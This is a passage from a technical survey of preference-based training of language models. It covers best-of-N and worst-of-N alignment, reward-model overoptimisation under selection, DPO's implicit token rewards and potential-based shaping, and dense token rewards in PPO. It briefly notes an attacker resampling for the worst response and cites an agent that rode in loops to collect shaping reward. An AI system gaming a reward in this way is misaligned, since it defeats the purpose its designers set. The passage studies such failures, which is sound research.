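| Worst of four | 99% | 87% |

Policy A is better for a single draw, but unlike the reference model, it gains nothing from repeated draws. Four draws from B include at least one excellent response 76 per cent of the time. The last row matters for safety because an attacker can send the same harmful request many times and keep the worst response.

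Chow and colleagues, as described in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), trained for best-of-N selection by placing the loss on the distribution of selected responses rather than on the policy itself, so training rewards a policy for its best candidate. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead changed the reward. They proved that for any decoding procedure, some transformed reward makes the ordinary KL-regularised objective produce the best policy for that procedure. In general, the right transformation depends on the policy it should produce, but for best-of-N and worst-of-N they were able to find good transformations on simple artificial distributions and reuse them on real models.

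The method has three steps:

1. **Calibration.** The reference model generates K = 100 responses to each training prompt, and the reward model scores them. A new response's calibrated reward $u$ is the share of these that it beats, with a tie counting as half.
2. **Transformation.** A function of $u$ emphasises the part of the ranking that matters for the decoding procedure. For best-of-4 the researchers chose $e^{10u}$, and for worst-of-4 they chose $-e^{-10u}$.
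3. **Reinforcement learning.** PPO maximises the transformed reward with the usual KL penalty.

Calibration is useful because the same raw score can belong to an excellent answer to one prompt and a mediocre answer to another. The next table shows the effect of the transformation by dividing the total gain in reward from the 1st to the 99th percentile into four parts.

| Improvement in percentile | $u$ (single draw) | $\log u$ (imitating best-of-N) | $e^{10u}$ (best-of-4) | $-e^{-10u}$ (worst-of-4) |
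|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | 9% | 50% | Below 1% | 59% |
| 10th to 50th | 41% | 35% | 1% | 40% |
| 50th to 90th | 41% | 13% | 40% | 1% |
| 90th to 99th | 9% | 2% | 59% | Below 1% |

Under $e^{10u}$, a policy earns almost the same reward for a poor response as for a median one, since best-of-4 will usually discard both. The logarithmic reward of vBoN and BOND, by contrast, mainly discourages poor responses. Both $u$ and $\log u$ are close to optimal for a single draw, but neither was the best choice for best-of-4 in the calculations of Balashankar and colleagues.

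The experiments used PaLM-2 S, with a larger model as the judge. Compared with the best earlier method, the best-of-4 win rate rose by up to 3 per cent on helpful dialogue and up to 8 per cent on Reddit summaries, and the worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness rose by up to 5 per cent. These are the largest gains over a range of KL penalties. The judge agreed with human preferences only about 77 per cent of the time. Part of the improvement may come from calibration alone, because the calibrated reward without a transformation also improved single-draw win rates on both dialogue tasks.

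Most of the extra computation goes into generating 100 reference responses per training prompt, or a million responses for 10,000 prompts. The developer generates them once and can reuse them in later runs. With 100 samples, the standard error of a response's estimated percentile is about 5 percentage points at the median and 1 point near the 99th percentile, where $e^{10u}$ changes fastest. Decoding still requires N draws.

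Training a model to do well over many samples can make its single answers worse. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) notes that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward of the best of $k$ responses is pass@k, the probability that at least one is correct. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) reports that training Mistral-7B-Instruct for pass@64 on the MATH problems raised pass@64 by 7.8 percentage points compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but lowered accuracy on a single attempt by 2.28 per cent. Best-of-64 selection also achieves pass@64 only if the selector recognises a correct answer whenever the 64 responses include one, which an imperfect reward model may fail to do.

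### Why more draws can make the answer worse

Suppose one response in 1,000 is very bad but gets the highest possible score because of a flaw in the reward model, which ranks all other responses correctly. Best-of-N returns a bad response whenever the N draws include one.

| N | Chance of returning a bad response | True win rate against one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% |
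| 30 | 3% | 94% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Below 1% |

The reward model's score for the selected response never falls as N grows, so it cannot be used to detect overoptimisation. Long training can also cause overoptimisation, but here it comes from selection alone.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how much reward best-of-N can lose in this way. They measure the reward model's quality by $\varepsilon^2$, its average squared error on the reference model's responses. They compare best-of-N with an ideal policy $\pi^*$, whose coverage $C$ is the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over its own responses. A low $C$ means that the reference model already produces most of what the ideal policy would. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average true reward of best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most about

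$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

The left term shrinks as N grows because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The right term grows because selection can make any response up to N times as likely, which can make the average squared error up to N times as large. With an error of $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the right term is 0.1 at N = 100 and reaches 1, the entire range of the reward, at N = 10,000.

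Even the best choice of N leaves a loss that scales with $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method has a loss that scales with $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The difficulty is that N has to be large to find rare good responses and small to avoid rare errors. Huang and colleagues separate the two tasks in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which samples responses with probability proportional to

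$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. A high score can raise a response's probability only by a limited factor that depends on β, no matter how many draws the developer makes. The algorithm achieves the best possible rate, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

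They tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini with up to 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model for reward models of four sizes.

| Test and method | 1.4B | 2B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
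| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N gave worse GSM8K answers than no selection. With the better reward models, it often did as well as pessimism, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, which used its best value of β while best-of-N was fixed at 8,192 draws.

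### The dispute over optimality

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion than the earlier analysis, which Block co-authored. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, among all methods that sample from the reference model and query the reward model. Both theorems are correct, and they do not conflict because they start from different assumptions.

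| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate under the true reward |
| Error of the reward model | Average squared error in the scores | Share of response pairs in the wrong order |
| Distance of the ideal policy from the reference | Average probability ratio | Probability in excess of M times the reference's |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
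| Best-of-N with a very large N | Overoptimises | Overoptimises |

The measure of success makes the biggest difference. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a true reward of 1 and all the others have rewards below 0.01. A method that misses the exceptional response gets an average reward below 0.01, when 1 was possible. But if it reliably returns a response from the top 1 per cent, it wins at least 99 per cent of comparisons, so finding the exceptional one could raise its win rate by at most 1 percentage point. The proof that best-of-N is suboptimal relies on rare responses with high rewards, and Sriraman and Block point out that such responses barely affect the win rate.

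The measure of error follows from this choice. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response best-of-N selects, so Sriraman and Block measure only the share of pairs that the scores put in the wrong order. If this share is $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ for pairs of reference draws, selection can raise it to at most $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$. Tiny errors in the scores can reverse the order of many nearly equal responses, while scores that are far off can still rank every response correctly. A low ranking error also can't guarantee a high average reward, so the favourable theorem doesn't apply to the earlier setting.

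According to both analyses, a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. If the ideal policy is the reference model restricted to correct answers, it raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so no rare response needs an unusually large increase. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why pessimism often had no significant advantage in their experiments. Sriraman and Block add that best-of-N with a tuned N mostly did better than pessimism there, in accuracy or in the number of draws.

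For chat, win rate matches how developers usually train reward models and compare systems. But under win rate, a slightly awkward answer and a dangerous one count equally if both lose the comparison. When rare failures do serious harm, average reward is the better measure, so the less favourable theorem is the relevant one.

Sriraman and Block also propose a simple protection against overoptimisation, which is to draw N responses and return a random one from the top N/M instead of the best. With 300 draws and M = 30, the rule chooses at random among the ten highest-scoring responses. In the example with one bad response in 1,000, bad responses would make up about 3 per cent of the top thirtieth, and the true win rate would stay near 95 per cent however many responses the developer drew. They give no experiments with this rule. Their extension to win rates against another model, such as GPT-4,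 also requires a limit on how much more likely any response can be under that model than under the reference. They consider a similar limit on the ideal policy unrealistic for long responses.

The best value of N, M or β depends on the reward model's true error, which the developer doesn't know. To choose one, the developer can try several values on held-out prompts and have people, or a judge independent of the reward model, compare the selected responses.

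## What a response-level preference says about individual tokens

Best-of-N selection and the DPO loss both treat a response as a whole, although a judge may have rejected it because of a single wrong number. Credit assignment means estimating how much each token contributed to the judgement. A DPO model gives every token a score, but preferences over whole responses are consistent with many other sets of token scores.

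### One action or many

The original derivation of DPO treats a complete response as one action that earns one reward, a setting called a contextual bandit. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues rederived the loss for a Markov decision process, in which each token is an action that can earn its own reward $r(s,a)$. The reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The table defines the main terms, using a half-finished solution to an equation as an example. In the example, a correct final answer earns a reward of 1, and the policy is equally likely to write "plus" or "minus" next.

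| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| State $s$ | The prompt and the tokens so far | The half-finished solution |
| Action $a$ | The next token | "plus" or "minus" |
| Value $V(s)$ | The average reward still to come | 0.6 |
| Q-function $Q(s,a)$ | The average reward still to come if the next token is $a$ | 0.3 for "plus", 0.9 for "minus" |
| Advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ | How much better the token is than the policy's average choice | −0.3 for "plus", +0.3 for "minus" |

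Adding a given token to a given text always leads to the same new state $s'$, so $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$. The value is zero at the end of the response because no reward remains. In RLHF, the value also includes future KL penalties of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ per token.

### Splitting the log-ratio into tokens

The best policy can be found by working backwards from the end of the response. Suppose that $V^*$, the highest achievable value, is already known for every state one token ahead. At state $s$, the policy should then choose its token probabilities to maximise the average of

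$$r(s,a) + V^*(s') - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

This is the KL-regularised objective that DPO solves for whole responses, with a token in place of the response and $r(s,a) + V^*(s')$ in place of the reward. The solution therefore has the same form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a) + V^*(s')}{\beta}\Big), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log Z(s)$$

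Taking logarithms gives the central result:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The left side is the implicit reward of a single token. The right side is the token's own reward plus the change in value that it causes, and this sum is the token's advantage under the best policy. If only the last token receives a reward, as with an ordinary reward model, the implicit reward of every earlier token is just the change in value that it causes.

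Summing over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the response's total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the prompt. Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ does in the original derivation, and this leaves the ordinary DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues include $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in their definition of $Q$, so the logits of the best policy are its Q-values divided by $\beta$, up to a constant at each state. This is why they describe a language model as a Q-function.

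The result requires that both responses start from the same prompt and run to their end, that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the reward of a response is a sum of token rewards. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) state the last assumption explicitly in their version of the derivation, in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*.

The most demanding assumption is that the policy is optimal for the judges' reward. The equation describes $\pi^*$, whereas training produces some $\pi_\theta$ from a limited set of pairs. Runs A and B had the same loss, but the preferred response ended with an implicit reward of 0.5 in one and −2 in the other, so at most one of the two policies could be optimal. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that token rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. Every language model, however badly trained, is therefore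 optimal for some token reward. A developer can always read the log-ratios as rewards, but the theorem does not guarantee that they are the judges' rewards.

### Potential-based shaping

The change in value in this equation is an example of potential-based shaping, a technique from the 1990s for helping agents learn when rewards are rare. Extra rewards along the way can speed up learning, but they can also change what the agent learns to do. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites the example of an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal but instead rode in a loop, repeatedly collecting the extra reward.

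Shaping avoids this by deriving the extra rewards from a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number attached to each state, with $\Phi = 0$ at the end:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent that returns to an earlier state gets back to the same potential, so the loop earns nothing extra. (This version has no discounting of later rewards, as is usual for language models.)

The proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged is a telescoping sum. Over the $T$ tokens of a response, the added terms come to

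$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every response to a prompt thus gains or loses the same amount, which changes neither the ranking of the responses nor the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The same argument works from the middle of a response. Starting at state $s$, the reward still to come changes by $-\Phi(s)$ whichever token comes next, so $Q$ and $V$ fall by the same amount and every advantage stays as it was. The KL penalty does not depend on the reward, so the proof also holds for RLHF.

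In one example, a four-token response earns a reward of 1 at the end. The first shaped version uses potentials of 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0, and the second uses 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.

| Token | Original reward | First shaped version | Second shaped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.1 |
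| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last token gets all the credit in the original version. The second token counts as a mistake in the first shaped version, and the first token gets most of the credit in the second shaped version. A judge who compares complete responses would make the same choices under all three.

### Why preferences cannot single out one token reward

Collecting more data does not remove the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that even exact preference probabilities for every pair of complete trajectories determine the reward only up to shaping, leaving aside steps that can never occur. In text, every partial response is a separate state, so each has a potential that can be chosen freely. The theorem includes comparisons between trajectories with different starting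 points, which force the potential to be the same at every start. Preference datasets compare only responses to the same prompt, so the starting potential can also differ between prompts.

Observing an expert's behaviour would not settle the question either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the behaviour of an optimal policy with an entropy bonus determines the reward only up to shaping and changes to events of probability zero. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shaping combined with positive scaling of the rewards corresponds exactly to rescaling a trajectory's total reward and adding a constant.

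Comparing fragments would remove the ambiguity, because the potentials at the two ends of a fragment do not cancel. In the example, the reward for the first two tokens is 0 in the original version but 0.1 in the first shaped version. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of arbitrary fragments, including single steps, determine the reward of every possible step. The proof assumes unlimited data and judges whose mistakes follow the noise model exactly. Judges may also find it hard to say whether half a sentence is better than a single word.

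The ambiguity is harmless for finding the best policy, since all the shaped rewards lead to the same one, but it matters to a developer who wants to know which token was responsible for the preference.

DPO produces one specific allocation of credit among tokens, the advantage, but this depends on the reference model and β as well as on the judges. Suppose the response AC has a reward of 1, every other response has a reward of 0, and the reference model starts with A half the time. With β = 1, a perfectly trained DPO model gives the following implicit rewards.

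| Reference model's probability of C after A | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

A and C are equally necessary in every row, but C gets almost no credit if the reference model would nearly always have written it. An implicit reward measures how much a token improves on what the reference model was likely to do, so a low reward does not mean that the token was unimportant.

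### Examples of implicit token rewards

The first evidence that DPO models assign credit sensibly came from hand-edited text. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards from their DPO summarisation model stood out at both errors and stayed at similar levels for the other tokens. They present this as a qualitative observation that needs larger tests.

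Similar results appear without preference data. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compared a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a checkpoint from halfway through its training. When the multiplier in a calculation of overtime pay was changed from 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit received a low reward. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared one model under two prompts, only one of which contained a fact about the user. The log-probabilities differed most at the words tied to that fact. Localised log-ratios therefore seem to be common whenever two versions of a model differ in what they know or have learned, and are only weak evidence of anything special about DPO. Inserting an error into a correct text is also an easy test, because the surrounding words still indicate the right answer.

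DPO's token-level rewards look worse on responses without planted errors. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show two answers to a grade-school mathematics problem. DPO gave high rewards to line breaks in both and did not single out the key amounts of money. They attribute this to the assumption that the policy is optimal, because a model that is confident but wrong gives a bad token a high probability. They also suspect that the reference model introduces outliers.

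*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025) compares DPO with DPO-BMC, a variant that gives extra weight to the tokens on which the two responses differ, on a held-out UltraFeedback pair. The prompt asks for the first of five numbers in descending order. DPO gave lower rewards to some of the incorrect tokens, but its rewards were nearly uniform across the response, while DPO-BMC separated the decisive tokens more clearly. Both examples come from researchers with a competing method, and each shows very little text.

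When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 score the tokens of preferred responses in an instruction-following dataset, the top 35.6 per cent of tokens accounted for 80 per cent of the reward. The reward was more concentrated than it would be under a uniform allocation, but it was still spread over many tokens.

The set of tokens with the largest implicit rewards also changes during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the overall ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit reward gradually approaches the final one, but the top fifth at earlier checkpoints only partly matches the final top fifth. In a separate run, where the model learned an explicit credit for each token, 33.6 per cent of the early top fifth remained in the top fifth at the end, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. Two developers who stop the same run at different times could therefore draw different conclusions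 about which tokens mattered.

### Tests against marked errors

A stricter test compares implicit rewards with errors that people have located. *ProcessBench* (2024) provides solutions to mathematics problems from four datasets of increasing difficulty. Expert annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that the F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at recognising sound ones. A model that approves every solution therefore scores 0, and one that recognises 90 per cent of the sound solutions but finds only 30 per cent of the errors scores 45.

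Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, trained DPO models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They scored each step by summing the implicit rewards of its tokens and applying the sigmoid, which worked better than summing from the start of the solution. They compared DPO with their own method, IPVRM, which labels every partial solution with the final outcome, so that each partial solution's score reflects how often solutions that begin this way succeed. The table also shows accuracy when each model selects the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions, averaged over two other tests.

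| Base model | DPO, F1 | IPVRM, F1 | DPO, best-of-N | IPVRM, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 39.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 38.3 | 19.9 | 20.7 |

DPO and IPVRM choose between complete solutions almost equally well, but DPO is clearly worse at locating errors. This is expected if whole-response labels determine the total score but not how it is divided among tokens. IPVRM uses no step labels, but its loss defines what a partial score should mean, and that definition selects one of the many possible divisions. The results still depend on how much weight each part of the solution gets. For Qwen3-0.6B, emphasising early parts raised the F1 score to 40.1, while emphasising late parts lowered it to 37.2 but improved best-of-N selection.

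Non-identifiability may not fully explain the difference between the two tests. The best-of-N candidates came from the same model as the training data, while the ProcessBench solutions have a different format. Gao and colleagues suggest that DPO had partly learned features of the training format.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports an F1 score of 43.2 for a DPO model based on Llama-3.1-8B, with 72.1 on the easiest dataset and 26.7 on the hardest. A model trained on step labels averaged 78.3, but it has 72 billion parameters, so the difference can't be attributed to the step labels alone.

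*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) makes the best case for implicit rewards. On the MATH problems, implicit rewards trained on less than 1/38 of the data outperformed a method that estimates the quality of each step from sampled continuations. Adding that method's step labels brought no improvement, but those labels are estimates. Researchers have also usually tested these reward models by best-of-N selection, which shows little about whether a model can judge single steps, as *ProcessBench* points out.

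Nikulkov also measured how accurately a reward model identifies the better of two responses from the first half of each. This tests the theory fairly directly, because if only the end of a response earns a reward, the implicit rewards so far should sum to the change in value since the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent on general preference pairs. TCRM, Nikulkov's method, adds penalties that make the score at each token predict the final score.

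| Model and method | Complete responses | First halves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary reward model | 83.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, DPO | 78.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, TCRM | 84.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reward model | 90.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 83.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, TCRM | 90.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary reward model | 93.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, DPO | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, TCRM | 93.6 | 88.9 |

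DPO's partial sums are almost as accurate halfway through a response as at the end, while an ordinary reward model is close to guessing on half a response. This is good evidence that the partial sums track quality, but it doesn't show that the right tokens change them, since the general style of the first half may already indicate the response's quality.

Another of Nikulkov's measurements suggests that no small group of tokens dominates the score. For the DPO version of Qwen3-8B, the squared change in score from one token to the next averaged less than 0.005, so a typical change was below 0.07. Scores partway through a response typically differed from the final score by about 3, so that difference must build up over many tokens. This fits the nearly uniform rewards in Jiang's example.

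### Where tuned models differ from their base models

One can ask where training changed the model instead of which tokens earned the reward. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, does this for models trained with verifiable rewards. It takes solutions to competition problems written by tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compares the next-token probabilities of the tuned and base models at every position. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and at most 0.69.

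The divergence was close to zero at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL, a model trained with GRPO, and at more than 83 per cent for DAPO, which has looser clipping and no KL penalty. On average, the divergence was largest at the start of a response, where the model chooses its approach, and rose slightly again towards the end, where it formats the answer and stops, though individual responses varied a great deal. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions, throughout the response.

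The kind of word poorly predicted where the tuned and base models differed. "The" was one of the most common tokens at positions with high divergence, yet most of its occurrences were at positions where the distributions had hardly changed. Even where the distributions differed, the tuned model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and 90 per cent for SimpleRL.

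In a test of whether these few positions mattered, one model wrote and the other chose the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition. The token counts include only choices that changed the text.

| Main writer | Model that chose some tokens | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
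| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

Changing a few per cent of the tokens was enough to produce or remove the whole benefit of training. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were substituted, so no single token was decisive. Many of the substituted tokens looked just as reasonable as the ones they replaced, and human annotators might therefore not have marked them as important.

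This is stronger evidence than a coloured example, because the researchers intervened and measured the effect. It also shows that giving all tokens equal advantages, as GRPO does, can have very uneven effects, since SimpleRL changed noticeably at fewer than 2 per cent of positions. But the result concerns mathematics problems with checkable answers, where an early choice of method can decide the outcome. A preference for a warmer tone could well involve small changes at many more positions.

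## Dense token rewards in reinforcement learning from preferences

A few per cent of the tokens can account for most of the benefit of training. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model's score is given only at the last token, so PPO must use that one score to determine which earlier tokens to make more likely. Dense rewards divide the credit among individual tokens or sentences, although the preference labels still apply to whole responses.

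### How PPO passes credit back through a response

The usual reward for token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, as Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, write it out, is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

The KL term applies at every token but contains no information about what judges prefer. PPO relies on the value model for that information, and trains it by minimising the squared difference between its prediction at each token and the reward that followed. Wang and colleagues note that the value model increases memory use, since the policy, reference, reward and value models all have to be in memory at once.

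PPO turns the value model's predictions into advantages by generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots. It starts from the one-step error, which is the token's reward plus the change in predicted value:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

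The discount γ is often 1 for language models. With λ = 0, the advantage is the one-step error, which has little noise but is wrong wherever the value model is wrong. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the value predictions for later tokens cancel, and the advantage is the total remaining reward minus $V(s_t)$. This is correct on average however poor the value model is, but it includes noise from the random sampling of every later token. Values of λ between 0 and 1 trade bias against noise.

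Suppose the value model predicts 0 everywhere, the final reward is 1, and the KL term is negligible. Then only the last one-step error is nonzero. With λ = 0.95 and no discount, the first of 200 tokens gets an advantage of 0.95¹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004. The table compares this with two alternatives.

| Reward and λ | Token 1 | Token 100 | Token 180 | Token 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end, λ = 0.95 | 0.00004 | 0.006 | 0.36 | 1 |
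| Spread evenly, λ = 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| All at the end, λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Spreading the reward evenly gives the first token about 2,700 times as much credit, even though it uses no information about which tokens were good. Setting λ to 1 also solves the problem of distance, but adds noise.

Potential-based shaping can help PPO only where its value model is wrong. Schulman and colleagues show that if the potential is the value function, a token's shaped reward is exactly the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ while the value model predicts 0 therefore gives the same advantages as using $\Phi$ as the value model without shaping. If the value model fits the shaped rewards perfectly, it predicts $V - \Phi$, so the potential cancels and the advantages are the same as without shaping.

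In mathematics, at least, PPO's value model is often poor at ranking possible next steps. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and estimated the true value of each from 256 continuations. For most of training, the value model picked the best of the five about as often as chance. Yet it explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns, which is the usual measure of fit. A value model can explain much of that variance by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it cannot tell a good next step from a bad one.

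### Dividing up the reward model's score

The cheapest token rewards come from the reward model's attention weights. To compute its representation of the last token, a transformer takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, average these weights over the attention heads of the last layer and rescale them to sum to 1 over the response. A token with weight $a_t$ then receives

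$$r_t = w\, a_t\, r(x,y) + (1-w)\, r(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[t = T]$$

where $w$ sets how much of the score is spread out. The reward model computes the weights anyway, so the extra cost is almost nothing, but it must use the same tokeniser as the policy. The table shows the average reward during PPO training.

| Task and policy | Reward at the end | Even spread | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
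| Reddit summaries, GPT-J 6B | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, training with attention weights reached ordinary PPO's best reward in less than half the steps. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across tokens achieved 86 per cent of the gain from attention weights, so most of the benefit did not depend on identifying which tokens mattered. An automatic judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the ordinary PPO model in 69 per cent of comparisons, but was not used to compare it with the model trained on evenly spread rewards.

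Attention weights are never negative, so every token gets a reward with the same sign as the total reward. A false sentence in an otherwise good answer is rewarded along with the rest. The sign is also partly arbitrary, because the Bradley-Terry model determines rewards only up to an additive constant.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, allow for negative contributions by scoring every prefix of the response and rewarding each token with the change:

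$$r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t})$$

If the score is 0.1 for the prompt alone and then 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 after successive tokens, the three rewards are 0.6, −0.1 and 0.2. A typical reward model already computes a hidden state at each position, so the method only has to apply the small output layer more often. Li and colleagues compared PPO models with their supervised starting points on two datasets, Nectar (question answering) and TL;DR (summaries). The table gives the win and loss percentages according to GPT-4.

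| Policy and dataset | PPO | PPO with attention rewards | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, Nectar | 33.5 / 31.5 | 28.5 / 31.5 | 59.5 / 20.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Nectar | 38.0 / 25.5 | 28.0 / 52.5 | 44.5 / 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Nectar | 28.5 / 22.0 | – | 33.5 / 28.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, TL;DR | 56.5 / 41.5 | 60.5 / 39.0 | 65.5 / 32.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, TL;DR | 79.0 / 19.5 | 78.5 / 21.5 | 78.5 / 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TL;DR | 61.5 / 30.5 | – | 67.0 / 23.0 |

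RED raised the reward model's score in all six settings, but results under GPT-4 evaluation clearly improved in only three (both LLaMA-7B settings and Qwen2.5 on TL;DR). In the other three, the margin of wins over losses changed by less than 3 points. Attention rewards did worse than ordinary PPO on Nectar, which Li and colleagues attribute to attention weights being a poor guide to what determined the score.

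Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that token rewards are finer than the judgements behind them, since raters react to claims, refusals and tone rather than to isolated words. Their method divides the score among sentences first:

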